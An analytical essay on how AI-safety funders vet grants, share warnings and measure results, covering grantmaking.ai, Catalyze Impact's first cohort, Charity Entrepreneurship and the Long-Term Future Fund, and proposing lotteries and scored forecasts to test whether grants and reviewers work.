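Regrantors can add independent judgment. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, an account by a Manifund regrantor, gives an example. The regrantor looked for projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded, and prompted three people to apply for money. Two of the grants went to projects that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on. The regrantor also left some exciting projects to funders who could evaluate them with less effort, and posted critical comments, which make it easier for other donors to disagree. But a regrantor is also one more person who can approve a grant alone, and is likely to know many of the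 applicants personally.

Grantmakers can save time by relying on a referral from someone they trust. In EA Funds' *December 2021* grant report, the Long-Term Future Fund describes giving $44,552 to two people who were building skills for AI safety support work. Another EA fund had referred them, and the Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on its recommendation. One of the two had also received money from Open Philanthropy. An outsider could take this as approval from three funders, although one of them had done little checking of its own. Referrals are a sensible way to make small grants quickly, but a funder should say when it has relied on one, so that nobody counts its grant as a second opinion.

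### Open calls and public reviews

An open call reaches people nobody would have thought to refer. The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI. Staff assessed all of them and invited 101 applicants to submit full applications. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. Few private donors could pay for this much assessment and support.

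Grantmaking.ai is meant to become a public database of AI safety projects that need money, with reviews from experts and anyone else who wants to comment, so that funders can share the work of vetting. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) argues that each new donor now has to piece together the same information from private emails and conversations. The site's makers also hope that people who write good reviews will build a public record and become grantmakers.

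The donor Anton Makiievskyi paid for a first round of $1 million, which opened in June 2026 with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the best commenters would get $100,000 of this to give away. The reviewers were Kidd, Gavin Leech of the research group Arb Research, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has donated over $1.5 million. They aimed to finish by July 28. Winners had to promise public updates every three months, as Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page also states. The organizers do not appear to have published a summary of the results by early December, so it is too soon to say whether public review led to better choices.

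One reader warned that the site's reviewers might follow the first few comments or famous names, and suggested collecting opinions privately before anyone saw the discussion. The team replied that it had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but had decided not to in this round. That makes it harder to tell whether several favorable reviews were reached independently. The team also worries that poor reviews could steer money to harmful projects, that public criticism could hurt people, and that applicants might treat the site as a popularity contest.

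Applicants also had to report any money they received elsewhere during the round. They could list applications to other funders on their profiles, but the announcement did not require them to report rejections. Donors would therefore learn of other funders' approvals more reliably than their rejections. This encourages donors to copy approvals but not rejections, which can give a harmful project five grants instead of one.

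If the first round goes well, the team hopes to give away about $1 million a month, or 40 grants averaging $25,000. If it accepted about 6% of applicants, as ACX Grants did, it would have to read more than 600 applications a month, and three part-time reviewers could not do that carefully.

### Can AI do some of the vetting?

The makers of grantmaking.ai want AI to help sort applications, gather background information, and tell donors when an organization is running out of money. Manifund has experimented with Manival, a tool that uses a language model to research and score proposals. Such tools could be most useful for checking facts. A model could search within minutes for earlier work on a supposedly new idea, and a grantmaker could then ask an expert about what it found.

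Using AI tools to score proposals is riskier than using them to search. If five funders rely on the same tool's score, it is as if four of them copied the fifth, and a good project that scores low has no other funder to try. Applicants can also run a similar model themselves and rewrite a proposal until it scores well. A harmful project with a 10% chance of approval might then have a much higher chance with every funder at once. Funders could limit both problems by writing down their own opinion before they look at the tool's score, and by using AI mainly to find questions for people who know the applicant.

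An AI tool also can't find information that nobody has written down. Much of what grantmakers know about an applicant comes from private conversations, and grantmakers have reasons to keep it out of a database.

### Do funders warn one another?

Funders sometimes warn one another in private, but usually only when someone asks. In *Select examples of adverse selection*, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund explained in 2023 why the fund seldom published its reasons for rejecting a project. Some of the reasons came from people who had spoken in confidence. Writing them up took time, and publicly criticizing an applicant could look like bullying. Publishing them might also lead other funders to reject the project without evaluating it, and discourage good applicants who feared publicity. Other funders often didn't ask about earlier rejections, and applicants didn't always mention them.

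The grantmaker listed anonymized cases, with some details changed, and said that other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects. One proposal was full of fashionable terms and endorsements, but the fund's staff could not tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research. A different funder had already rejected another applicant. When the grantmaker asked why, that funder described serious doubts about the project leader's competence, which mattered because the field was sensitive.

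Several donors told a colleague at the fund that they had backed a project because they were sure the fund would approve it and they could pay sooner. In several of these cases, the fund had already rejected the project, which the donors could have learned by sending one email.

Warnings can also be wrong. The grantmaker once had doubts about an applicant's history, then learned that another funder had already funded the applicant, apparently without making the same checks. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the doubts proved justified. If the other funder had heard them first, a good project might not have been funded.

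Berger told Smith that two of the largest funders, Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation (which holds about a quarter of OpenAI), try to share notes on areas they both fund. But Muehlhauser wrote that he had specific information that made him doubt some of SFF's recent grants, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same choices. A reader suggested that Coefficient share with SFF some of what it knew about applications. This would help most with projects that might do harm, because SFF's temporary grantmakers have only a month or two to discover the risks themselves.

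A list of rejections without reasons would be a poor solution. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down most projects because it thought the money could do more elsewhere, and another donor might reasonably disagree. Funders need to know whether another funder rejected a project for that reason or because it seemed dangerous.

Application forms could ask which funders had already said no, and for permission to contact them. The new funder would then ask each of them whether they know of any reason, apart from value for money, not to fund the project. Suppose one of five funders knows of a serious danger and the other four don't. If each of the four has an independent 10% chance of approving the project, its chance of being funded is 34%. If asking the question reveals the danger 80% of the time, and all four then refuse, that chance falls to about 7%.

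A false warning would spread as easily as a true one and could shut a founder out of the whole field. A funder that gives a warning should therefore stick to facts that others can check, such as a broken contract or a specific dangerous result. The funder that receives the warning should let the applicant respond before it decides, if it can do so without exposing a source.

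## What became of the organizations that passed through these safeguards?

Several of these organizations are doing well and a few have closed. Nobody yet knows how much the safeguards contributed to either outcome, because incubators and funders mostly publicize their successes and rarely track the applicants they rejected. Three programs have published enough for outsiders to examine their organizations as a group: Catalyze Impact, Charity Entrepreneurship and the Long-Term Future Fund.

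### Catalyze's first eleven organizations

Catalyze wrote down its criteria for success in 2023, before it had the money for a program. Its pilot ended in February 2025, so most of the deadlines for meeting those criteria have passed.

| Target from 2023 | Result so far |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | In 2025 Catalyze reported nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal Research and $15,000 for Wiser Human |
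| Within two years, good research, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | Wiser Human has posted a paper online; the two years end in February 2027 |
| At least three in five participants find a co-founder and still work with them four months later | 11 of the 16 founders Catalyze named had a partner by spring 2025, though some may have met elsewhere |
| More than 80% of graduates would recommend the program | 85% rated the in-person phase at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done |

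The 30% target was a poor fit for this cohort. It required four of the eleven organizations to raise $1 million each, but at most two would have done so even if every organization had received exactly what it requested. When Catalyze Impact introduced the cohort, only TamperSec, which is developing a secure box for AI hardware, asked for more than $1 million. Netholabs was looking for investors and named no sum. The other nine wanted between $50,000 and $700,000.

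Luthien raised $190,000, or 38% of the $500,000 it wanted, and Wiser Human raised $15,000, about 4% of the $400,000 it wanted. Both may have raised more since. Catalyze was also short of money. When it was preparing to take applications, it had raised about $130,000 of the $635,000 it had asked donors for.

The co-founder figure looks better than it is. Seven of the eleven organizations had only one founder when Catalyze announced them. Two of those founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, then became co-founders of Coordinal, which raised the number of founders with a co-founder from nine to eleven. The pair were still together four months after the program but separated four months later, so a check after a year would have counted them as a failure.

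Records show what at least six of the eleven did next. Two were the companies that became Coordinal, which Mehta put into hibernation in 2026. Wiser Human finished a study of how AI agents should raise the alarm when their task conflicts with a rule. It spent the whole grant on computing, mainly for 60,000 tests. It also released its code and planned further experiments.

Luthien, which builds tools to control untrustworthy AI models, got most of its early money from a one-time $150,000 grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Its founder, Dhyani, listed that grant and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with individuals giving the rest. CoMotion's *Luthien*, a listing at the University of Washington, names a second co-founder. TamperSec was advertising three jobs in March 2025, just after the program. Christian Larsen writes on his website that he spends most of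 his time at Netholabs, which he co-founded, building datasets on brains and behavior.

The other five described plans that someone could check now. Aintelope, which studies whether brain-like mechanisms can make AI behave safely, expected to publish two or three papers by the end of 2025. Anchor Research planned to run AI agents for days or weeks to see whether they drifted from their goals, and Live Theory wanted to support about four researchers and developers. AI Leadership Collective planned to train 25 employees of leading AI companies to introduce safety measures at work. One of its founders later described her project as AI safety communications and said it had seed funding, so that plan may have changed. More Light, which protects insiders who challenge AI companies, may have good reason to say little in public. Donors would learn more from a yearly table of such goals and results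 than from the three promising examples Catalyze picked.

In March 2026, Catalyze claimed on its program page that the majority of its roughly 15 organizations had raised six or seven figures, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. For that to be true, at least eight must have raised $100,000 or more. Luthien and Coordinal did, and six others could easily have done so, since most of the first cohort were asking for that much. But the page doesn't break down the amounts, and the claim would hold even if no organization had raised $1 million. Coordinal counted toward the majority in March, but its follow-on grant fell through weeks later.

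Wiser Human had the least money of the three organizations Catalyze singled out, yet it completed a piece of research and kept working. Netholabs collects data for whole brain emulation, the attempt to copy a brain's workings in software. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and that funding them before human-level AI arrives is probably not cost-effective. If that is right, Netholabs could raise millions and improve Catalyze's statistics yet do little for safety.

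Other AI safety incubators have published less about their results. Three cohorts of BlueDot's incubator week have produced 11 companies, which together have raised over $500,000. The program offers each team $50,000, so its own grants could account for nearly all of that.

### Which charities have outsiders confirmed?

Charity Entrepreneurship has a longer record and works in fields where results are easier to measure. Its *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) covers 23 charities launched in four years. By the incubator's own estimate, 40% were at least as cost-effective as the strongest charities in their fields, another 40% were doing good but less of it or less clearly, and 20% had closed or might close. The 23 charities had received $1.88 million in launch grants and gone on to raise over $22.5 million.

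One reader found the success rate implausibly high for young, small charities, and noted that the same post was recruiting applicants. Another asked whether the measurement was circular, since the incubator chooses ideas that its research rates highly and may then rate a charity highly for carrying out one of them. Charity Entrepreneurship agreed that this was a real concern and thought outside evaluation was the best answer. It also argued that charities should succeed more often than companies, because so few charities compete to do the most good that many easy opportunities remain.

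In December 2024, AIM (2024) listed six charities that had received favorable reviews or substantial grants from outside organizations. All six dated from 2021 or earlier and made up about a quarter of the original 23, while AIM had estimated 40%. The estimate could still be right, because outsiders had not reviewed every charity and about a quarter of the reviews AIM knew of were not public. By then AIM had launched more than 40 charities, over half of them in the previous two years, and it acknowledged that the vast majority had been assessed only internally.

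The six also had different kinds of support. GiveWell recommended $8.2 million over five years for Fortify Health, which adds iron and vitamins to flour in India, and estimated that its work would do eight times as much good as giving people the same money in cash. GiveWell also recommended $500,000 for Family Empowerment Media, which broadcasts family planning advice on Nigerian radio, but it had not evaluated the charity in depth. That money was for a randomized trial of whether the broadcasts work.

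Ambitious Impact's *Impact Review*, a later collection of updates written by the charities themselves, includes some results that are hard to dismiss. In Healthy Futures Global's pilot in the Philippines, the share of pregnant women tested for syphilis rose from 14% to over 96%, and the country's health department decided to offer such care nationwide.

Kaya Guides, which treats depression in India through videos and short weekly calls, also shows how far off early projections can be. In 2023 its team thought the program could improve well-being 45 times as cost-effectively as cash transfers once it was large. In 2024 it was about 0.7 times as cost-effective as cash, at roughly $140 per person. The program is still small, and its founders expect costs to fall steeply as it grows, but their goal for the end of 2026 was about five times the cost-effectiveness of cash. Several of the results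 that Charity Entrepreneurship highlighted in 2023 were projections of this kind, so the six outside endorsements are much better evidence than the 40% estimate. But the endorsements show only that some of the incubator's charities are good, since their founders might have started something equally good without it.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund backed far more projects than any incubator, making over 820 grants before it closed in August 2026. Its early recipients included Robert Miles, who received $39,000 in 2019 for his videos about AI safety, and Alex Turner, a doctoral student who received $30,000 for alignment research and later joined Google DeepMind. Both became well known in the field. But two successes among hundreds of grants prove little, and both men had started their work before the fund paid for it.

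In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed the outcomes of 23 of the fund's grants from 2018 and 2019. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and 6 had gone worse. He found too little information to judge the other 6, which accounted for more than a third of the money. That is a respectable result for speculative grants, but the sample is less than 3% of the grants the fund went on to make. Sempere also relied on public information and did not interview the recipients, so he could easily have missed private failures and unpublished useful work.

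The fund closed because its managers wanted to do other things, as one of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and not because of a poor result or a missed target. Few others were making AI safety grants when the fund started in 2017, but many do now. Some of the grants this manager liked best went to individuals, companies or work close to politics. These grants created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, and the manager had begun to avoid considering such grants.

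The manager also doubts that a lack of time to evaluate grants is the main obstacle to spending the coming billions well. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving holds nearly the opposite view. The manager thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice overlooked ideas, and that full-time grantmakers rarely develop the deep knowledge this takes.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to give roughly $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund and distribute the rest themselves. Most of their share will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform recently started by Oliver Habryka, who was one of those managers. Evaluators there rank projects, each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and donors who want to support the same project split the cost. Habryka's organization waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.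 A reader replied that the larger conflict would remain, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

The managers did not pass on the fund's name, because they thought its track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) takes the same position. Giving What We Can had relied on its own evaluation of the old fund since 2023, but it will not apply that evaluation to the new one and plans to assess the new team in early 2027. It approached eight grantmakers about an evaluation in 2026, and only one, which works on nuclear weapons, was ready. If the managers are right, even an excellent record would mainly be evidence that a few people chose well, and much weaker evidence that small first grants work when others give them.

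### Why good results do not prove that a safeguard worked

None of these programs has a comparison group. Over 200 people applied for Catalyze's pilot, according to its 2025 job advertisement, and people who stand out among 200 may do well without help. TamperSec's founder had been working on his company full-time since September 2024, before the pilot began, with support from several other programs. If six of the eleven would have raised $100,000 anyway, Catalyze could truthfully report that most of them had raised six figures even if the pilot made no difference.

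Rejected applicants can also do better than expected. Apart Research did not get the grant it was counting on from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2025, but it was still operating in mid-2026 with about four full-time staff, according to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI safety projects. Apart might have achieved far more with the grant, so its survival doesn't show that the money was unnecessary. But a funder that tracks only its grantees won't learn how the applicants it rejected have fared.

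Founders' own estimates cannot fill this gap. Participants in Catalyze's pilot thought it had put them about 11 months ahead on average. But they had to guess what they would have done otherwise, and they had reason to be generous because they might want more introductions from the incubator later. Mehta said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. He is probably right, since he met both of his first co-founders there, but the founders and donors might still have done better to put their time and money into something else.

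The amount of money an organization has raised is easier to verify, but a grant from Catalyze Impact's own seed funding network is less independent evidence of its merit than a grant from an unconnected funder, because the network's donors are partly relying on their trust in the incubator.

It is also hard to credit one safeguard when an organization has gone through several. The founders of Luthien and Coordinal all passed Catalyze's selection, received mentoring and raised small first grants. Luthien has added a co-founder, while Coordinal has closed. Since both had much the same treatment, the difference must have come from something else, such as the ideas, the people or luck.

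None of Catalyze's targets measures harm. If nobody has noticed any among its roughly 15 organizations, that is only slightly reassuring. If 5% of new organizations were harmful, as in the earlier made-up batch of proposals, a group of 15 would still contain no harmful ones 46% of the time. At a rate of 18%, this would happen about one time in 20. The Long-Term Future Fund has made enough grants that rare harms could be detected. If 1% of its grants had been harmful, there would be about eight cases to find. But someone would have to look, and the harm might appear years later in a different organization, as Epoch AI's critics believe happened with Mechanize.

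### Studies that could tell

The simplest improvement would be to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, as Sabrina Howell did. Lightcone Commons already asks evaluators to rank projects, expects to give away $15–25 million in its first round and plans a new round about every three months. If it kept the rankings and contacted unfunded applicants two years later, it could produce the field's first comparison of this kind. The result would apply mainly to borderline projects, and it would understate how useful the grants were if rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

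Awarding grants by lottery shows their effect more clearly. Reviewers first remove proposals that are weak or might be dangerous, and the funder then draws at random from those the reviewers can't tell apart in quality. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. Because chance alone decides which proposals in the draw are funded, a later difference between winners and losers is probably due to the grant, if there are enough of both.

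The main obstacle to measuring whether grants help is the small number of teams. Suppose 20% of teams without a grant are doing useful work two years later, and a grant raises this to 40%. A study would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even an effect that large. A program that can find ten pairs of nearly equal teams in each round would need eight rounds. Several incubators could reach that number sooner by measuring the same outcomes and pooling their results.

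This kind of lottery tests whether the money or the program helps, but not whether reviewers choose well, because everyone in the draw has roughly the same score. To test the reviewers, a funder would have to give a few grants at random to proposals they ranked lower, excluding any they considered dangerous. If those projects did as well as the top-ranked ones, the rankings would be adding little. Funders may dislike paying for projects they think are second best, but a few $25,000 grants would cost far less than years of relying on reviews that don't work.

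Random assignment can also separate the effects of safeguards that usually come together. A funder with 160 new grantees could draw lots to decide which 80 agree to a shutdown criterion, then draw again to decide which 80 get a paid adviser. About 40 would have both and about 40 neither. The funder could then compare all the grantees who had an adviser with all those who didn't, and do the same for the shutdown criterion. Grantmaking.ai's organizers hope for about 40 grants a month, which would let them enroll 160 grantees in four months. The outcomes would take much longer, and the funder would again be able to detect only large differences.

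Funders can test reviewers' forecasts without awarding grants by lottery. Before a grant is made, reviewers write down how likely the project is to reach a specific result, and someone scores the forecasts later. A common method counts success as 1 and failure as 0, then squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A reviewer who gives a project an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The scores have to be compared with a benchmark, because if only one project in ten succeeds, someone who answers 10% every time averages 0.09 without knowing anything about the projects.

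FutureSearch has published forecasts like this for named AI safety projects at different levels of funding, and many are due to be scored at the end of 2028. For Palisade Research, the result being forecast is that two separate congressional or agency documents cite findings it publishes after August 2026. For ControlAI, it is 250 lawmakers' signatures, about twice as many as it had. These results are precise enough to score, but they can fail to capture how useful a project is. FutureSearch notes that AI companies privately use tools made by the research group Transluce and seldom credit outside toolmakers in public, so a very useful tool could count as a failure.

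Forecasts for each level of funding would be especially valuable to donors, because they estimate what the money changes. But each project receives only one level of funding, so nobody can check its other forecasts. Lotteries would also help test these forecasts across many projects. Suppose forecasters expect full funding to raise the average chance of success from 10% to 30%. If a donor fully funds a random half of 160 such projects, about 24 of the funded projects and 8 of the others should succeed. If the two numbers are nearly equal, the forecasters were too optimistic about what the money would do.

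Funders could ask for forecasts of harm in the same way. For each grant, reviewers could estimate the chance that within three years an AI developer will use the team's method to train stronger models, or that a founder will leave to start a company that speeds up AI. Either event might be harmless, and most grants would lead to neither. But someone would have to check every grant on the agreed date, including those whose recipients had stopped sending updates.
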